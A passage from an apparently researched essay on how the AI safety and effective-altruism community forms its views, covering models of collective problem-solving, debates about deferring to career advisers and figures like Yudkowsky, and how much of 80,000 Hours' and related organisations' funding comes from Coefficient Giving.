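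Larger groups also gain less from limiting communication. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1% drug, those who shared everything reached the right answer 99.12% of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. Those who heard from only two colleagues were right every time but took 1,977 rounds. Waiting that much longer for less than one percentage point of accuracy is particularly unattractive to people who think AGI could arrive by 2030. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that cutting communication is generally poor advice, since a group can do better by collecting more data, recruiting more people, or having some members test the option they think is worse.

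The part of Zollman's work that held up is his conclusion that a group should not abandon an option before testing it properly. Rosenstock and colleagues found this in every version of the model they examined, and *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* makes it the basis of a wider review. The diversity of views that keeps researchers testing each option has to be temporary. Zollman showed that stubbornness can preserve this diversity as well as isolation can, but researchers who are both stubborn and isolated may never agree, even after the evidence is clear.

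It is hard to tell whether AI safety resembles the 50.1% case or the 53% case. The field now has thousands of authors, which should make early bad luck matter less. But nobody can yet test a safety technique on the much more capable systems it may eventually have to control, so the evidence may be weak however many people collect it. So although it is sensible for one team to drop a disappointing line of research, the field may be making the same mistake as Palmer's readers if every team drops it in the same year.

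Advisers could help prevent this without withholding information. In simulations in *Better than best*, groups whose members each adopted a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available. Similarly, advisers could suggest several options that each improve on someone's current plan, instead of sending everyone to the top-ranked option.

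### Different tools for the same problem

In a 2004 paper, Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim, which they summarised as "diversity trumps ability". If they are right, a field that hires only the most impressive candidates could do worse than one that picks at random from the capable ones. In a 2014 critique, *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson repeated their simulation and examined the theorem they offered in support.

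Hong and Page found in a simulation that a group of ten problem-solvers chosen at random beat a group of the ten best. The solvers search for the highest of 2,000 points around a circle, each with a random height. Each solver is an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, such as 10, 6, 17, which makes 6,840 possible solvers. This example solver looks 10 places ahead and moves there if that point is higher, then looks 6 ahead, then 17, then 10 again, and stops after three failures in a row. A solver's ability is the average height at which it stops, over all starting points. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one got stuck, and the search ends when none of them can find a higher point.

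The lists that Thompson published from her own run make it fairly clear why. Her ten best solvers used only 10 of the 20 possible step lengths between them, and three of the ten were the numbers 6, 10 and 17 in different orders. A random group she listed used 19. A group gets stuck only at a point that is higher than every point its steps can reach. If the heights are random, that is true of about 1 point in 11 for a group with 10 step lengths and 1 in 20 for a group with 19. The best solvers had almost twice as many places to get stuck. (Her random group was a little lucky, since ten random solvers use about 16 step lengths on average, which gives 1 point in 17.)

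Thompson assembled groups with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure and found that they did worse than the typical random group. She concluded that the success of random groups came from randomness, not diversity. But the measure compares solvers' lists of step lengths position by position, so it treats 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different although they contain the same steps. Ten solvers could get the maximum diversity score with only ten step lengths among them. Her test is good evidence against the measure, but weaker evidence against the idea that a group benefits from a wider set of tools.

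Her objection to the theorem is much more damaging. Hong and Page assumed that every solver sometimes fails alone, that some solver can always improve on any solution except the best one, and that many copies of one solver do no better than a single copy. Thompson illustrated the consequence with six solvers. A group of 50 drawn at random, with repeats allowed, will almost certainly include all six, so it will always find the answer. If 10,000 are drawn and only the best 50 are kept, those 50 will almost certainly all be copies of the best solver, so they will fail whenever it does and the random group will outperform them.

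Page advised employers to keep the theorem in mind when choosing 200 people from thousands. Thompson replied that it doesn't apply to hiring, and she is right, because equally good applicants are still different people. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) goes further and proves an opposing theorem, "ability trumps diversity", from assumptions it presents as more realistic. Since changing the assumptions can reverse the result, which theorem applies depends on which assumptions fit the work.

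Later simulations reported in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* suggest that random groups tend to search more widely than groups of experts when a problem has many misleading partial solutions and many possible ways to search. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research finding that diversity matters more when people are estimating a quantity, while ability tends to matter more in difficult technical or mathematical problems. On this evidence, a team forecasting AI progress has more to gain from varied members than a team trying to prove a theorem about learning algorithms.

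### Which differences the models support

The people in all these models want the same thing. Kitcher's researchers even agree about which method is better. Hong and Page's solvers can all tell which of two points is higher, whereas AI safety researchers often disagree about whether a result is progress. The models are therefore no reason to hire people with different ultimate aims, and they are compatible with the view that shared aims help. Because they start with a known goal, they also can't show how a group should choose one, so they don't address Cremer's deeper worry that humanity has not yet worked out what a good future would be.

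The models support variety in what people work on and in the tools they use. They support variety in belief mainly as a way to get those two kinds, which a funder could also get by paying people to test ideas they doubt. The variety doesn't have to exist within each team. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found that mixing people with different abilities worked best, but that people with similar knowledge did better in the long run when grouped together, because this preserved differences between groups. An organisation that hires like-minded people may therefore do no harm if other organisations hire for different views, though it is more worrying if they all hire for the same conclusions.

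None of the three main models includes sex, race, class or nationality. A critic who uses them to argue for demographic diversity has to show that people from different backgrounds bring different tools or choose different problems, and the small regional differences in the EA Survey suggest this can't be assumed. Sina Fazelpour and Daniel Steel added social groups to a version of Zollman's model in 2022. When people tended to conform to members of their own group, mixed communities learned better than homogeneous ones, but only if the conformity was mild. The benefit arose because contact with the other group weakened the pressure to conform.

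Some reasons to want a more representative field have nothing to do with solving problems faster. People whose lives AI will change may have a claim to be represented in decisions about it, even if their presence makes the research no better. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* distinguishes a group with an even spread of differences, which Hong and Page modelled, from one that mirrors the population, and warns that arguments for one kind of diversity may not justify another.

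Nobody has the numbers needed to apply the models to AI safety as it is today. Safety researchers run automated tests far more often than they study people. If early work on a method is the most productive, as in Kitcher's simplest model, another study of people should add more than another automated test, unless such studies have very little promise. But at the prices that Bo and colleagues' interviewees gave, one large study of people costs as much as hundreds of computational papers.

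## Does career advice encourage people to defer to a few authorities?

People can also come to agree by deferring to the same source. Everybody defers constantly. For example, most people who believe that the Earth orbits the Sun couldn't give a specific argument for it. So the criticism must be that effective altruists defer too much, or on the wrong questions, and that career advice makes this worse.

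### Facts, priorities and plans

The arrival date of AGI is a question of fact, though a very hard one, and events will eventually show whose forecasts were good. Which problem matters most depends on values as well as facts. Someone who knew everything about malaria and AI would still have to decide how much to care about people not yet born. The best choice of job depends heavily on the person taking it, and the experts know very little about that person.

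Joey Savoie's *Deference Culture in EA* (2022) uses the charity evaluator GiveWell to illustrate the difference between facts and values. A donor who wants to save lives with high confidence can reasonably defer to GiveWell on malaria. GiveWell is much less sure how to weigh extra income against lives saved, so a donor has less reason to defer to it on that question. On career plans, Denise Melchin observed in *My mistakes on the path to impact* (2020) that no independent panel of experts was investigating which jobs she might excel at.

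People who defer on one question end up deferring on others. A forecast of AGI by 2030 makes AI look more urgent, which moves AI safety to the top of a list of priorities, and readers then treat the list as an instruction. Someone who would never let 80,000 Hours choose their job may still have taken both the forecast and the ranking from it, which leaves them with few options.

### Savoie's complaint

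Savoie co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities. He said he often met highly involved effective altruists who had adopted others' views on which problem or career to choose without looking into the question themselves. He didn't want everyone to defer less, and thought a newcomer with a settled career who gives 10% to GiveWell's recommended charities has made the ideal decision for the time he wants to spend. But he saw a real loss when someone with years in the movement, who knows of good projects that others have missed, splits her donations evenly between the movement's pooled funds because she assumes the grantmakers know better.

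He suggested how deference might shrink with experience:

| Experience | Can defer on | Should investigate |
|---|---|---|
| One book, and an hour a week or less for under a year | Which specific charities are best | Whether GiveWell is the best evaluator |
| Three books, and a year or two in a local group | Which overlooked problems are worth considering | Which problem to focus on |
| Two years leading a group and one working at an EA organisation | What a particular organisation should plan | Their own ethical and epistemic trade-offs |
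| Years of full-time work, including on questions about the movement itself | How similar charities compare | The biggest weaknesses in the movement's views |

Savoie used "investigating" to mean reading the original arguments and the best critics. Asking the leader of the local group would just be deferring to someone else.

The table suits donors better than people choosing careers. A donor who deferred to the wrong people can give elsewhere next year, but a student may have to pick a degree or a first job while still in the top row. Savoie partly allowed for this by saying that anyone choosing a career mainly for its impact should research the options well enough to understand them, and not just pick from the top of a list.

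Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, asked which other cultures Savoie was comparing effective altruism with. In his experience, law and graduate students deferred about as much but were less likely to admit it. Another commenter replied that effective altruists defer a lot by their own standards. Kokotajlo agreed, and said he had been frustrated by how much people deferred on AI timelines, a subject he knew well. Nobody in the discussion had figures on how much people defer.

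### How advice becomes pressure

In a 2023 interview for 80,000 Hours, Alex Lawsen, who then managed its advisers, described people who see technical AI safety research ranked first and conclude that they have to do it. He called this a disadvantage of ranked lists. Some struggle for years in work that doesn't suit them, he said, while others correctly rule themselves out and then decide that they are no use at all.

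The lists also partly reflect what the organisation has had time to study. The forum post *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours' research that might help with job-search frustrations* pointed out that 80,000 Hours rarely misses an opening at an effective-altruist organisation but never hears of many great jobs elsewhere. A career may be missing from the recommendations because it is worse or because nobody has checked it, and readers can't easily tell which.

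An adviser's introductions could also encourage deference. An advisee who wants a second opinion will naturally ask the people they met this way, most of whom already work on the problem the adviser recommended. These people may give good advice about how to do the work, but they are unlikely to say that the problem is overrated. This is an inference from how advising works, and nobody seems to have recorded how often it happens.

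The best account of the social pressure is Richard Ngo's *The career and the community* (2019). Ngo, who worked in AI safety, was writing about jobs at effective-altruist organisations, which were then the highest-status jobs in the movement. The people who gave out money and advice worked at these organisations. They were older and better connected, believed in the work, and didn't want to criticise their friends' employers. Young people admired them and wanted to stay in their circle.

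Each organisation also had a reason to encourage as many applications as possible. The more people applied, the more selective and prestigious the jobs became, and the more they seemed worth applying for. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people treat others' choices as evidence even though those others were also following the crowd. Applicants then tended to forget to ask, as they usually would, how much better the fifth-best candidate would be than the sixth.

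On this account, people can follow advice too closely even if nobody gives bad advice. Ngo noted that earning to give became uncool even though no leading figure disparaged it. He warned that his post contained many unsubstantiated claims, and it includes no data on applicants' motives. Still, the mechanism is plausible and would apply equally well to AI safety jobs today.

Ngo found the case for epistemic modesty (giving other people's opinions a lot of weight) compelling, so he was not arguing for more self-confidence. He thought the mistake was deferring to a small group while ignoring a much larger one, and he concluded that effective altruists should be wary whenever their career advice differs from standard advice.

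### What 80,000 Hours tells its readers

80,000 Hours has told people fairly plainly to think for themselves. In an 80,000 Hours interview about the organisation's key ideas, Todd said that people focus a lot on its particular rankings, but that these are only ways to brainstorm options. He said readers should then assess those options through a full decision process that considers their own circumstances. The organisation has also published anonymous interviews, and acknowledges that the advice in them sometimes explicitly contradicts its own.

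Lawsen thought people's contribution depends far more on how well a job suits them than on which job is best for the average person, so he advised them to try things and look for signs that they are doing exceptionally well. One of the mistakes he saw most often was an unwillingness to think things through for oneself.

80,000 Hours is right to ask readers to think hard about which problems matter most and to test several careers, but the incentives discourage both. Testing several careers may take months, while reading the top of a list takes a minute. A reader who decides after careful thought that some problem other than AI matters more has done what 80,000 Hours asked, but will have to meet a higher standard when applying for an advising call.

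Readers may also defer to a view that 80,000 Hours doesn't hold. According to its *Our mistakes*, a public list last updated in early 2023, a staff member informally polled several highly engaged effective altruists in early 2020. The respondents thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers two to five times more highly, relative to other work on the long-term future, than its staff did. They also thought it wanted about twice as much of the movement's labour to go into AI as it actually did.

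This poll was very small and informal, but it is the closest thing to a measurement of how readers misunderstand the advice. If even well-informed readers exaggerated the message that much, people who heard it second-hand may have exaggerated it more. The error might be smaller now, if only because 80,000 Hours has moved much closer to the views those readers attributed to it.

80,000 Hours found this kind of mistake hard to correct. The obvious remedy was a post saying that most effective altruists should not work on AI, but a similar post about earning to give had caused a much stronger reaction than intended. The organisation therefore chose milder measures, such as longer lists of careers and a podcast episode that discussed doubts about the movement's focus on AI. It also admitted that it had been slow to decide which of its articles expressed a "house view" and which gave only their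 writers' opinions. Readers who saw the same claim in three articles might not have known whether it was the organisation's view or one employee's.

### People who regret deferring

Melchin's essay is the most detailed first-hand account. She found effective altruism in 2012, a few months before starting university, and wanted to be a researcher. From about 2015 to 2019, the main message she took from the movement was to defer rather than trust her own judgement, though nobody explained to whom she should defer. She gave up political work because she believed effective altruists saw little value in it. She also stopped trying to do well in her mathematics degree, since grades seemed unnecessary for the jobs she expected to get.

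In 2018 she applied for about seven jobs, all at effective-altruist organisations. She reached the last stage four times, but her only offer was a trial at Open Philanthropy, which fell through because it couldn't arrange a visa. She was unemployed or underemployed for more than two years. In January 2020 she started an entry-level data job in the British civil service, which made her much happier, and she was promoted within the year.

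80,000 Hours had said that the movement was "talent-constrained", meaning it lacked skilled people more than money. Melchin took this as a promise of a job. Looking back, she thought she had listened to the version of the advice that circulated in the community and neglected the organisation's written advice, which told people to keep their options open and have backup plans. She also had dependents, but had followed encouragement to take risks that was aimed at well-credentialed graduates without responsibilities.

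She would have done better to follow what 80,000 Hours had written, so her case doesn't show that following its advice is a mistake. She also wasn't sure that the problem was how much she had deferred. She had deferred on a vague question, "what should I be doing?", to an even vaguer authority, "the community". She thought she should have split the question into parts, such as which problems mattered, which roles were promising and which of those suited her, and decided whom to trust on each.

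Ngo had a similar experience. When he was looking for a job, he was convinced that getting into AI safety would be easy, but he couldn't recall reading any 80,000 Hours article that said so. He had mostly picked up the idea from the students around him.

*Our mistakes* describes a call before 2019 in which an 80,000 Hours adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The advisee published the research to advance their career and later regretted it, fearing that it could help lay the groundwork for dangerous technologies. This is a stronger example of harm from deferring to an adviser, because the advice came directly from the adviser and no one else had distorted it.

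These accounts show how deference can go wrong but not how often. People who deferred and ended up in a job they love have little reason to write an essay about it. In the comments on Melchin's essay, one person argued that even a badly garbled version of 80,000 Hours' advice was better than no guidance, which is what most graduates get. Melchin's husband replied that the garbled advice had probably set her career back by about two years for no gain, and that simple advice tends to crowd out more careful advice. He also praised how seriously 80,000 Hours takes such mistakes.

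There is some evidence that the advice influences people less than its critics fear. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy followed up with some of the people whose career changes 80,000 Hours had counted among its greatest successes in 2018. Several said the organisation had played a much smaller part than it claimed, and she estimated that it had overstated its impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. But 80,000 Hours thought one reason was that the wider community often helps people change careers anyway, so these people may have deferred to someone else instead.

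### Deferring to Eliezer Yudkowsky

Beliefs about how dangerous AI is also affect careers. In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel responded in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk more than to anyone else who was smart and had spent a long time on the subject. He worried most about newcomers, who may not know how much the experts disagree.

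Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected advanced nanotechnology no later than 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In 2008 he defended a scenario in which a few programmers with little computing power have a key insight and their AI rapidly transforms the world. Progress in AI since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power.

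Garfinkel acknowledged that these examples were cherry-picked. After a long discussion, he wrote that he had not properly supported his main claim, because he hadn't explained how to weigh the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights. He still thought the predictions showed a bias towards drama and overconfidence. He also thought the reaction to the "dignity" essay was evidence of deference, since the essay contained few new arguments and would have had much less effect if someone else had written it.

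Ngo objected that people who break new ground will always have mixed records, while people who never make bold claims have no record to criticise. He would defer to Yudkowsky on which ideas to take seriously, but adjust Yudkowsky's probabilities for overconfidence. Garfinkel answered that the community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%.

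Ngo and Garfinkel were partly answering different questions. For a student deciding whether to read about AI risk at all, Ngo's test seems better, because an original thinker is worth hearing even if he is often wrong. Someone choosing between AI policy and preventing pandemics needs a probability, and originality is poor evidence that a person's probabilities are accurate. Garfinkel's post doesn't show that career advisers caused anyone to defer to Yudkowsky, and 80,000 Hours aired doubts about the focus on AI in a podcast interview with Garfinkel.

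### Why a newcomer should often defer

A good career choice in AI safety could depend on machine learning, economics, politics and moral philosophy, and nobody masters all of these before their first job. Newcomers who insist on working everything out for themselves will probably do it badly, and may take many years.

In reply to Savoie, the researcher Stefan Schubert argued more generally that people weighing up an action should in general give their own beliefs about its effects no more weight than other people's. He thought that most people give their own beliefs far too much weight, and that effective altruists had moved away from this habit but probably not far enough. He often saw people on the EA Forum criticise long-standing practices without considering whether those who had spent years on the question might know something they didn't.

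Another commenter asked for specific examples of people deferring too little. Schubert said he couldn't demonstrate any, because whether someone should have deferred depends on whether the consensus was right. Stories about people deferring too much have the same problem.

Savoie replied that experienced people and organisations had advised against starting Charity Entrepreneurship and FTX, both of which he considered extremely valuable. FTX collapsed five months later, so one of his two examples of the benefits of ignoring advice came to support caution instead. But deferring wasn't safe either, since 80,000 Hours had presented Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, as a positive example on its website.

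Savoie also argued that the number of hours people have spent on a question can be misleading. An institute may hire people who already hold certain views, so their later agreement reflects how they were chosen as well as their thinking. Outsiders also often assume that somebody has carefully compared all the possible problems, when much less of this work has been done.

Even when someone should take other opinions into account, averaging them can be a mistake, as a further reply to Savoie showed. Suppose Ana and Raj both start out thinking that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by some date. Ana finds evidence that raises her estimate to 50%, and Raj finds independent evidence that raises his to 25%. If Ana averages the two, her estimate drops to 37.5%. But Raj's evidence should raise her estimate, even though he is less confident than she is. The original odds were 1 to 9. Her evidence multiplied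 them by 9 and his by 3, so the combined odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. Ana can work this out only if she knows where Raj started and what evidence he has seen.

### Keeping one's own impression separate

People can defer without losing this information if they keep their "independent impressions" separate from their "all-things-considered beliefs", which include deference. The EA Forum's reference page *Independent impression* defines an independent impression as a belief formed without deferring to what others believe. It can reflect their arguments, but not the mere fact that they hold a view. The idea seems to have started with a comment by a reader called Rolf Nelson on the blog Overcoming Bias, and it came back into use around 2017.

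The rule is to form an impression first, then adjust it for what other people think, and say which of the two one is reporting. A commenter on Melchin's essay gave the example of someone who thinks an event has a 33% chance when 100 respected forecasters put it at about 10%. This person should privately lower their estimate. But they should still submit 33% to anyone collecting forecasts from the whole group, because the collector already has the other 100 forecasts and would otherwise count them twice.

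Hidden deference misleads because it makes one opinion look like many. Suppose ten people say that AI safety is the most important problem, and that each independent judgement to that effect doubles the odds that it is true. Someone who starts at even odds should move to 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%, if all ten judged independently, but only to 2 to 1, or 67%, if nine copied the first. A newcomer hears the same ten statements either way. If the newcomer is persuaded and repeats the claim without saying why, the next newcomer will hear it from eleven people.

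People's conclusions alone leave out useful information, even when nobody has copied anyone else's. In another example from the comments on Melchin's essay, a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, is the best choice only if AI risk is high and the institute is the best organisation working on it. Alice, Bob and Carol start by giving each condition a 50% chance. Alice and Bob then see strong evidence that the risk is high, which raises their estimate of that condition to 90%. Carol sees equally strong evidence that the institute is the best. All three therefore put the chance that the grant is the best choice at 45%. But combining Alice's and Bob's evidence gives at most 49%, while combining Bob's and Carol's gives 81%.

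People's errors can overlap even if they don't copy one another, because they may have read the same books, trained with the same mentors or got their jobs because they shared an assumption. If n advisers are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have correlation r, the average of their opinions is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n - 1)r) independent opinions.

| Number of advisers | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
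|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

If advisers' judgments have a correlation of 0.5, 20 advisers are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more from the same circle would never bring the total above two. The 0.5 is illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation among people who advise on AI safety careers. It probably also differs between questions, and could be high for when AGI will arrive but low for whether a particular manager is good to work for.

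When errors overlap this much, whom someone asks matters more than how many people they ask. If an advisee replaced one of the 20 with an equally accurate person whose errors were unrelated to the others', the group would be worth about 2.9 independent advisers instead of 1.9. That assumes the advisee gives the outsider about a third of the total weight. If all 20 opinions counted equally, the figure would be only 2.1. An outsider who knew much less about AI than the others would deserve less weight, and a newcomer may find it hard to tell how much less.

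## How much of the money comes from one funder?

Advisers in the same circle may also share a source of income. Coefficient Giving provides most of 80,000 Hours' money, supports several of the programmes that train its readers, and funds many of the non-profits that might hire them. Its share of an organisation's funding is well documented only for 80,000 Hours. For most of the training programmes and employers, public records show that Coefficient gives them money but not how much they get from other sources.

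### 80,000 Hours

By January 2026, 80,000 Hours had received about £45 million in donations, and it lists Coefficient as having given "over £20 million". Coefficient's share is therefore at least 44%, and could be much higher because the listed range has no upper limit. The next largest donor is anonymous and gave between £1 million and £2 million.

The funder's records give a better estimate. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) listed 13 grants to 80,000 Hours between 2017 and 2025, worth $39.4 million. At about $1.28 to the pound, that is roughly £31 million, or 68% of the £45 million. Coefficient also gave money in 2026, which may raise these figures.

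The table below compares those grants with the yearly totals in 80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts*. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Open Philanthropy grants | Income from all sources | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.13 | 2.03 | 0.73 |
| 2018 | 0.51 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| 2019 | 4.80 | 7.18 | 2.39 |
| 2020 | 3.46 | 5.21 | 3.15 |
| 2021 | none | 1.21 | 3.41 |
| 2022 | 4.25 | 4.72 | 6.66 |
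| 2023 | 15.92 | 17.80 | 9.06 |
| 2024 | 6.60 | 12.74 | 10.38 |
| Total | 36.7 | 52.5 | 36.9 |

Over these eight years, the grants equalled about 70% of 80,000 Hours' income. They also almost exactly equalled its spending, but 80,000 Hours was saving part of its income, so other donors may still have funded some of that spending.

Single years in the table can mislead, because a charity often spends a grant after the year the funder awards it. When Open Philanthropy (2017) made its first grant, it expected 80,000 Hours to hold a substantial part in reserve for the second year. Open Philanthropy would release about $375,000 for second-year marketing only if the first year's results were good. Several grants were awarded in October and probably paid mostly for the following year. This helps explain how 80,000 Hours spent $3.4 million in 2021 with no new grant, and why the five grants of 2023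 far exceeded its spending that year. The accounts may also record part of a grant as income later than the funder lists it.

Combining the years in pairs reduces the problem. The grants were worth 45% of income in 2017–18, 67% in 2019–20, 72% in 2021–22 and 74% in 2023–24. So 80,000 Hours has become more dependent on this funder as it has grown, though most of the increase came between 2017–18 and 2019–20.

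### How the share grew

Open Philanthropy at first limited how much of the budget it would cover. It planned to make its 2018 grant the smallest of three amounts: $1.25 million, whatever 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017, or enough to bring its bank balance to $3.75 million. The amount from other donors turned out to be the smallest, so Open Philanthropy gave $510,000. (Subtracting the first grant from 80,000 Hours' 2017 income leaves about $900,000, so the two organisations evidently counted donations differently.)

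The rule kept the funder from giving more than everyone else combined, and it gave other donors a reason to contribute, since each dollar they gave could bring in another. The rule can't have applied for long, because the 2019 grant was $4.8 million, more than four times what other donors gave in 2018, judging by the accounts. In 2020, Open Philanthropy set the size of its grant by combining committee members' judgements.

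From 2022 it also made separate grants for marketing, which totalled $10.6 million by 2025, or 27% of the money on the list. 80,000 Hours spent $2.83 million on marketing in 2024. If the $2.4 million marketing grant of October 2023 was for 2024, it covered about 85% of that cost. The funder that supports 80,000 Hours' advisers therefore also paid for much of the advertising that brought them so many applicants.

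### What would happen if Coefficient left

80,000 Hours clearly depends on one funder. Its income from sources other than these grants averaged about $4 million a year in 2023 and 2024, and some of that may be late instalments of earlier grants. Even if it all came from other donors, it would cover only 38% of the $10.4 million budget for 2025. On $4 million a year, 80,000 Hours would be a little larger than it was in 2021, when it spent $3.4 million and had the equivalent of 14.5 full-time staff.

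Between 2017 and 2024, 80,000 Hours received $15.6 million more than it spent, which would pay for about 18 months at the 2025 level. In its review that year, it said it wasn't fundraising. Its savings would give it time to adjust to one bad decision by a funder, but it would still have to find new donors or shrink.

Some donors presumably give elsewhere because they assume Coefficient will pay, and they might return if it stopped. Others left because they disagreed with the work. One commenter on a report by the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) said that they and their wife had been among 80,000 Hours' largest donors from 2014 to 2018 but no longer shortlisted it. The couple had met too many people who left promising careers after hearing that they would do more good in AI safety.

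This donor described a second group of sceptics, who do put AI first but think 80,000 Hours has led people into jobs that make AI more powerful rather than safer. The donor did not share that view. Koehler replied that both disagreements were reasonable and that she personally worried about the second. The exchange suggests that 80,000 Hours can't replace Coefficient's funding just by asking more people for money, since some of the obvious candidates have already considered giving and decided against it.

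Some of the money from other donors also originally came from Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy). For example, the EA Infrastructure Fund gave 80,000 Hours between £400,000 and £1 million in 2019 and 2020. It is one of the EA Funds, a group of pooled funds that gets a very significant part of its money from Coefficient, according to CEARCH.

### Other advisers and training programmes

80,000 Hours is not unusual in depending on one funder. CEARCH counted $419 million in "meta" funding in effective altruism from 2021 to 2023. Meta funding pays for work that helps the movement do more good, such as recruiting people, raising donations and comparing causes. Open Philanthropy gave $299 million of the total, or 71%. GiveWell, the second largest funder, gave $41 million and itself received money from Open Philanthropy.

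CEARCH left out money from FTX because the company's bankruptcy had led to demands that the money be returned. The 71% would be lower if CEARCH had included that money, and higher if it had traced the money that Open Philanthropy gave to other funders.

If one donor provides 71% of the money for a group of organisations, the average organisation, weighted by size, gets 71% of its money from that donor. Some can get a smaller share only if others get a larger one. 80,000 Hours gets about 70%, which is close to the average for work of this kind, although the two figures cover different periods. One organisation can diversify by winning over another's donors, but the whole group can't do so without new money from other donors or smaller budgets.

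Coefficient's records show grants to several other organisations that advise or train people. High Impact Professionals received $251,110 in 2025. It has a very small staff, so the grant was probably a large part of its budget. Training for Good received $461,069 for its running costs and a fellowship in European technology policy.

Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*, a copy of the funder's record, lists about $2.5 million over two years for BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses. *Global Challenges Project — General Support (November 2024)*, Longterm Wiki's copy of another of the funder's records, lists $496,000 for student workshops on AI safety and biosecurity. Neither record gives the recipient's total income, so they show that the recipients share a funder but not how much they depend on it.

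The evidence on MATS is vaguer. Transformer reported that a "tight circle of EA-aligned donors" pays for much of the field's training, including MATS and ARENA, another programme for people entering technical safety research. It did not say how much each donor gives.

The best available evidence on who funds effective-altruism groups at universities is the accounts of the Effective Ventures Foundation. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which was still part of the foundation in the year to June 2025, supported over 100 of these groups that year. The foundation named donations from individuals and grants from Open Philanthropy as its main sources of income. But the foundation's £12.1 million income covered several projects, including 80,000 Hours for the first nine months, so the accounts don't show what share of the university groups' support came from Open Philanthropy.

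### The employers

*Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours, says that most of the organisations on the 80,000 Hours job board are "largely funded by grants". It doesn't say how many of those grants come from Coefficient. The statement also counts organisations, not jobs, so a company with 50 openings counts the same as a non-profit with one.

80,000 Hours has published a breakdown of its job-board placements by organisation for 2018 to 2024. Matching it with Coefficient's grants would show what share of placements were at organisations that Coefficient also funds, but nobody seems to have published that figure.

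The guide discusses five AI safety organisations and projects as examples of what philanthropy has made possible: METR, MATS, BlueDot Impact, the *AI 2027* scenario, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Coefficient has funded at least two of them, BlueDot and IAPS. MATS belongs to the group that Transformer described. The guide says that METR's best-known research and *AI 2027* relied on philanthropy but doesn't name the donors, so the true number could be higher. These are only five examples, picked to show the value of grants, so they are weak evidence about the job board as a whole.

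Besides keeping an employer open, a funder can influence what it does, as happened at IAPS. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient, thought the institute should run a fellowship to teach practical policy skills. IAPS had already considered the idea, and his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead. Coefficient also gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a large AI company to start an organisation. Catherine Brewer, who works at Coefficient, thought the grant probably wouldn't have happened if Coefficient had moved more slowly, because both researchers had other offers. Without Coefficient's money, and if nobody else had stepped in, those employers would have had no jobs for an adviser to recommend.

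Dependence is much weaker outside the non-profits. AI companies pay their safety researchers from investment and sales, so Coefficient can't close a safety team at Anthropic or Google DeepMind by withholding a grant. Governments pay their staff from taxes. But 80,000 Hours says that many people at government AI safety institutes gained their experience in grant-funded fellowships or research programmes. Philanthropy therefore still helps determine who is qualified for those jobs.

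Universities are somewhere in between. Open Philanthropy gave Friedrich Schiller University Jena $828,979 to develop a test of AI systems' knowledge of chemistry. The university would survive without that money, but the project might not, and a researcher hired to work on it might lose their post. Measuring how much an advisee's job depends on Coefficient would therefore require finding out who pays for the post, not just whether the institution has ever had a grant.

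### Coefficient's share of the field

80,000 Hours' guide also cites an estimate that Coefficient provided "well over 50%" of all philanthropic funding for AI safety through 2024. It reports that donors gave the field about $9 million in 2017, and that Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. The guide's best guess is that all philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion.

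Coefficient gave the non-public $400 million figure to the guide's writer, who used to work there. Transformer's total from published grants is much lower, at just over $205 million since January 2024 for groups "navigating transformative AI". This is probably partly because Coefficient files some relevant grants under other headings. Its grants to 80,000 Hours, for example, come under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Coefficient also makes grants that it doesn't publish, so adding up a single category in its database gives too low a total.

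Other funders are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million that year, more than twice its 2024 figure, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026). Coefficient gave over four times as much as these two combined.

The gap may be starting to narrow. The running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a pace of about $354 million a year. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million. If all three met these figures and Coefficient spent $1 billion, Coefficient would provide about two-thirds of the four funders' total. In 2025, it provided more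 than 80% of the combined total from itself, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The comparison is rough because it leaves out many donors and assumes that Longview keeps up the pace of an exceptional six months.

These funders aren't fully independent of one another either. Open Philanthropy gave Longview $15.2 million for general support in October 2024. Longview would have had a harder time growing without that grant, though the grant doesn't mean Longview's donors agree with Coefficient.

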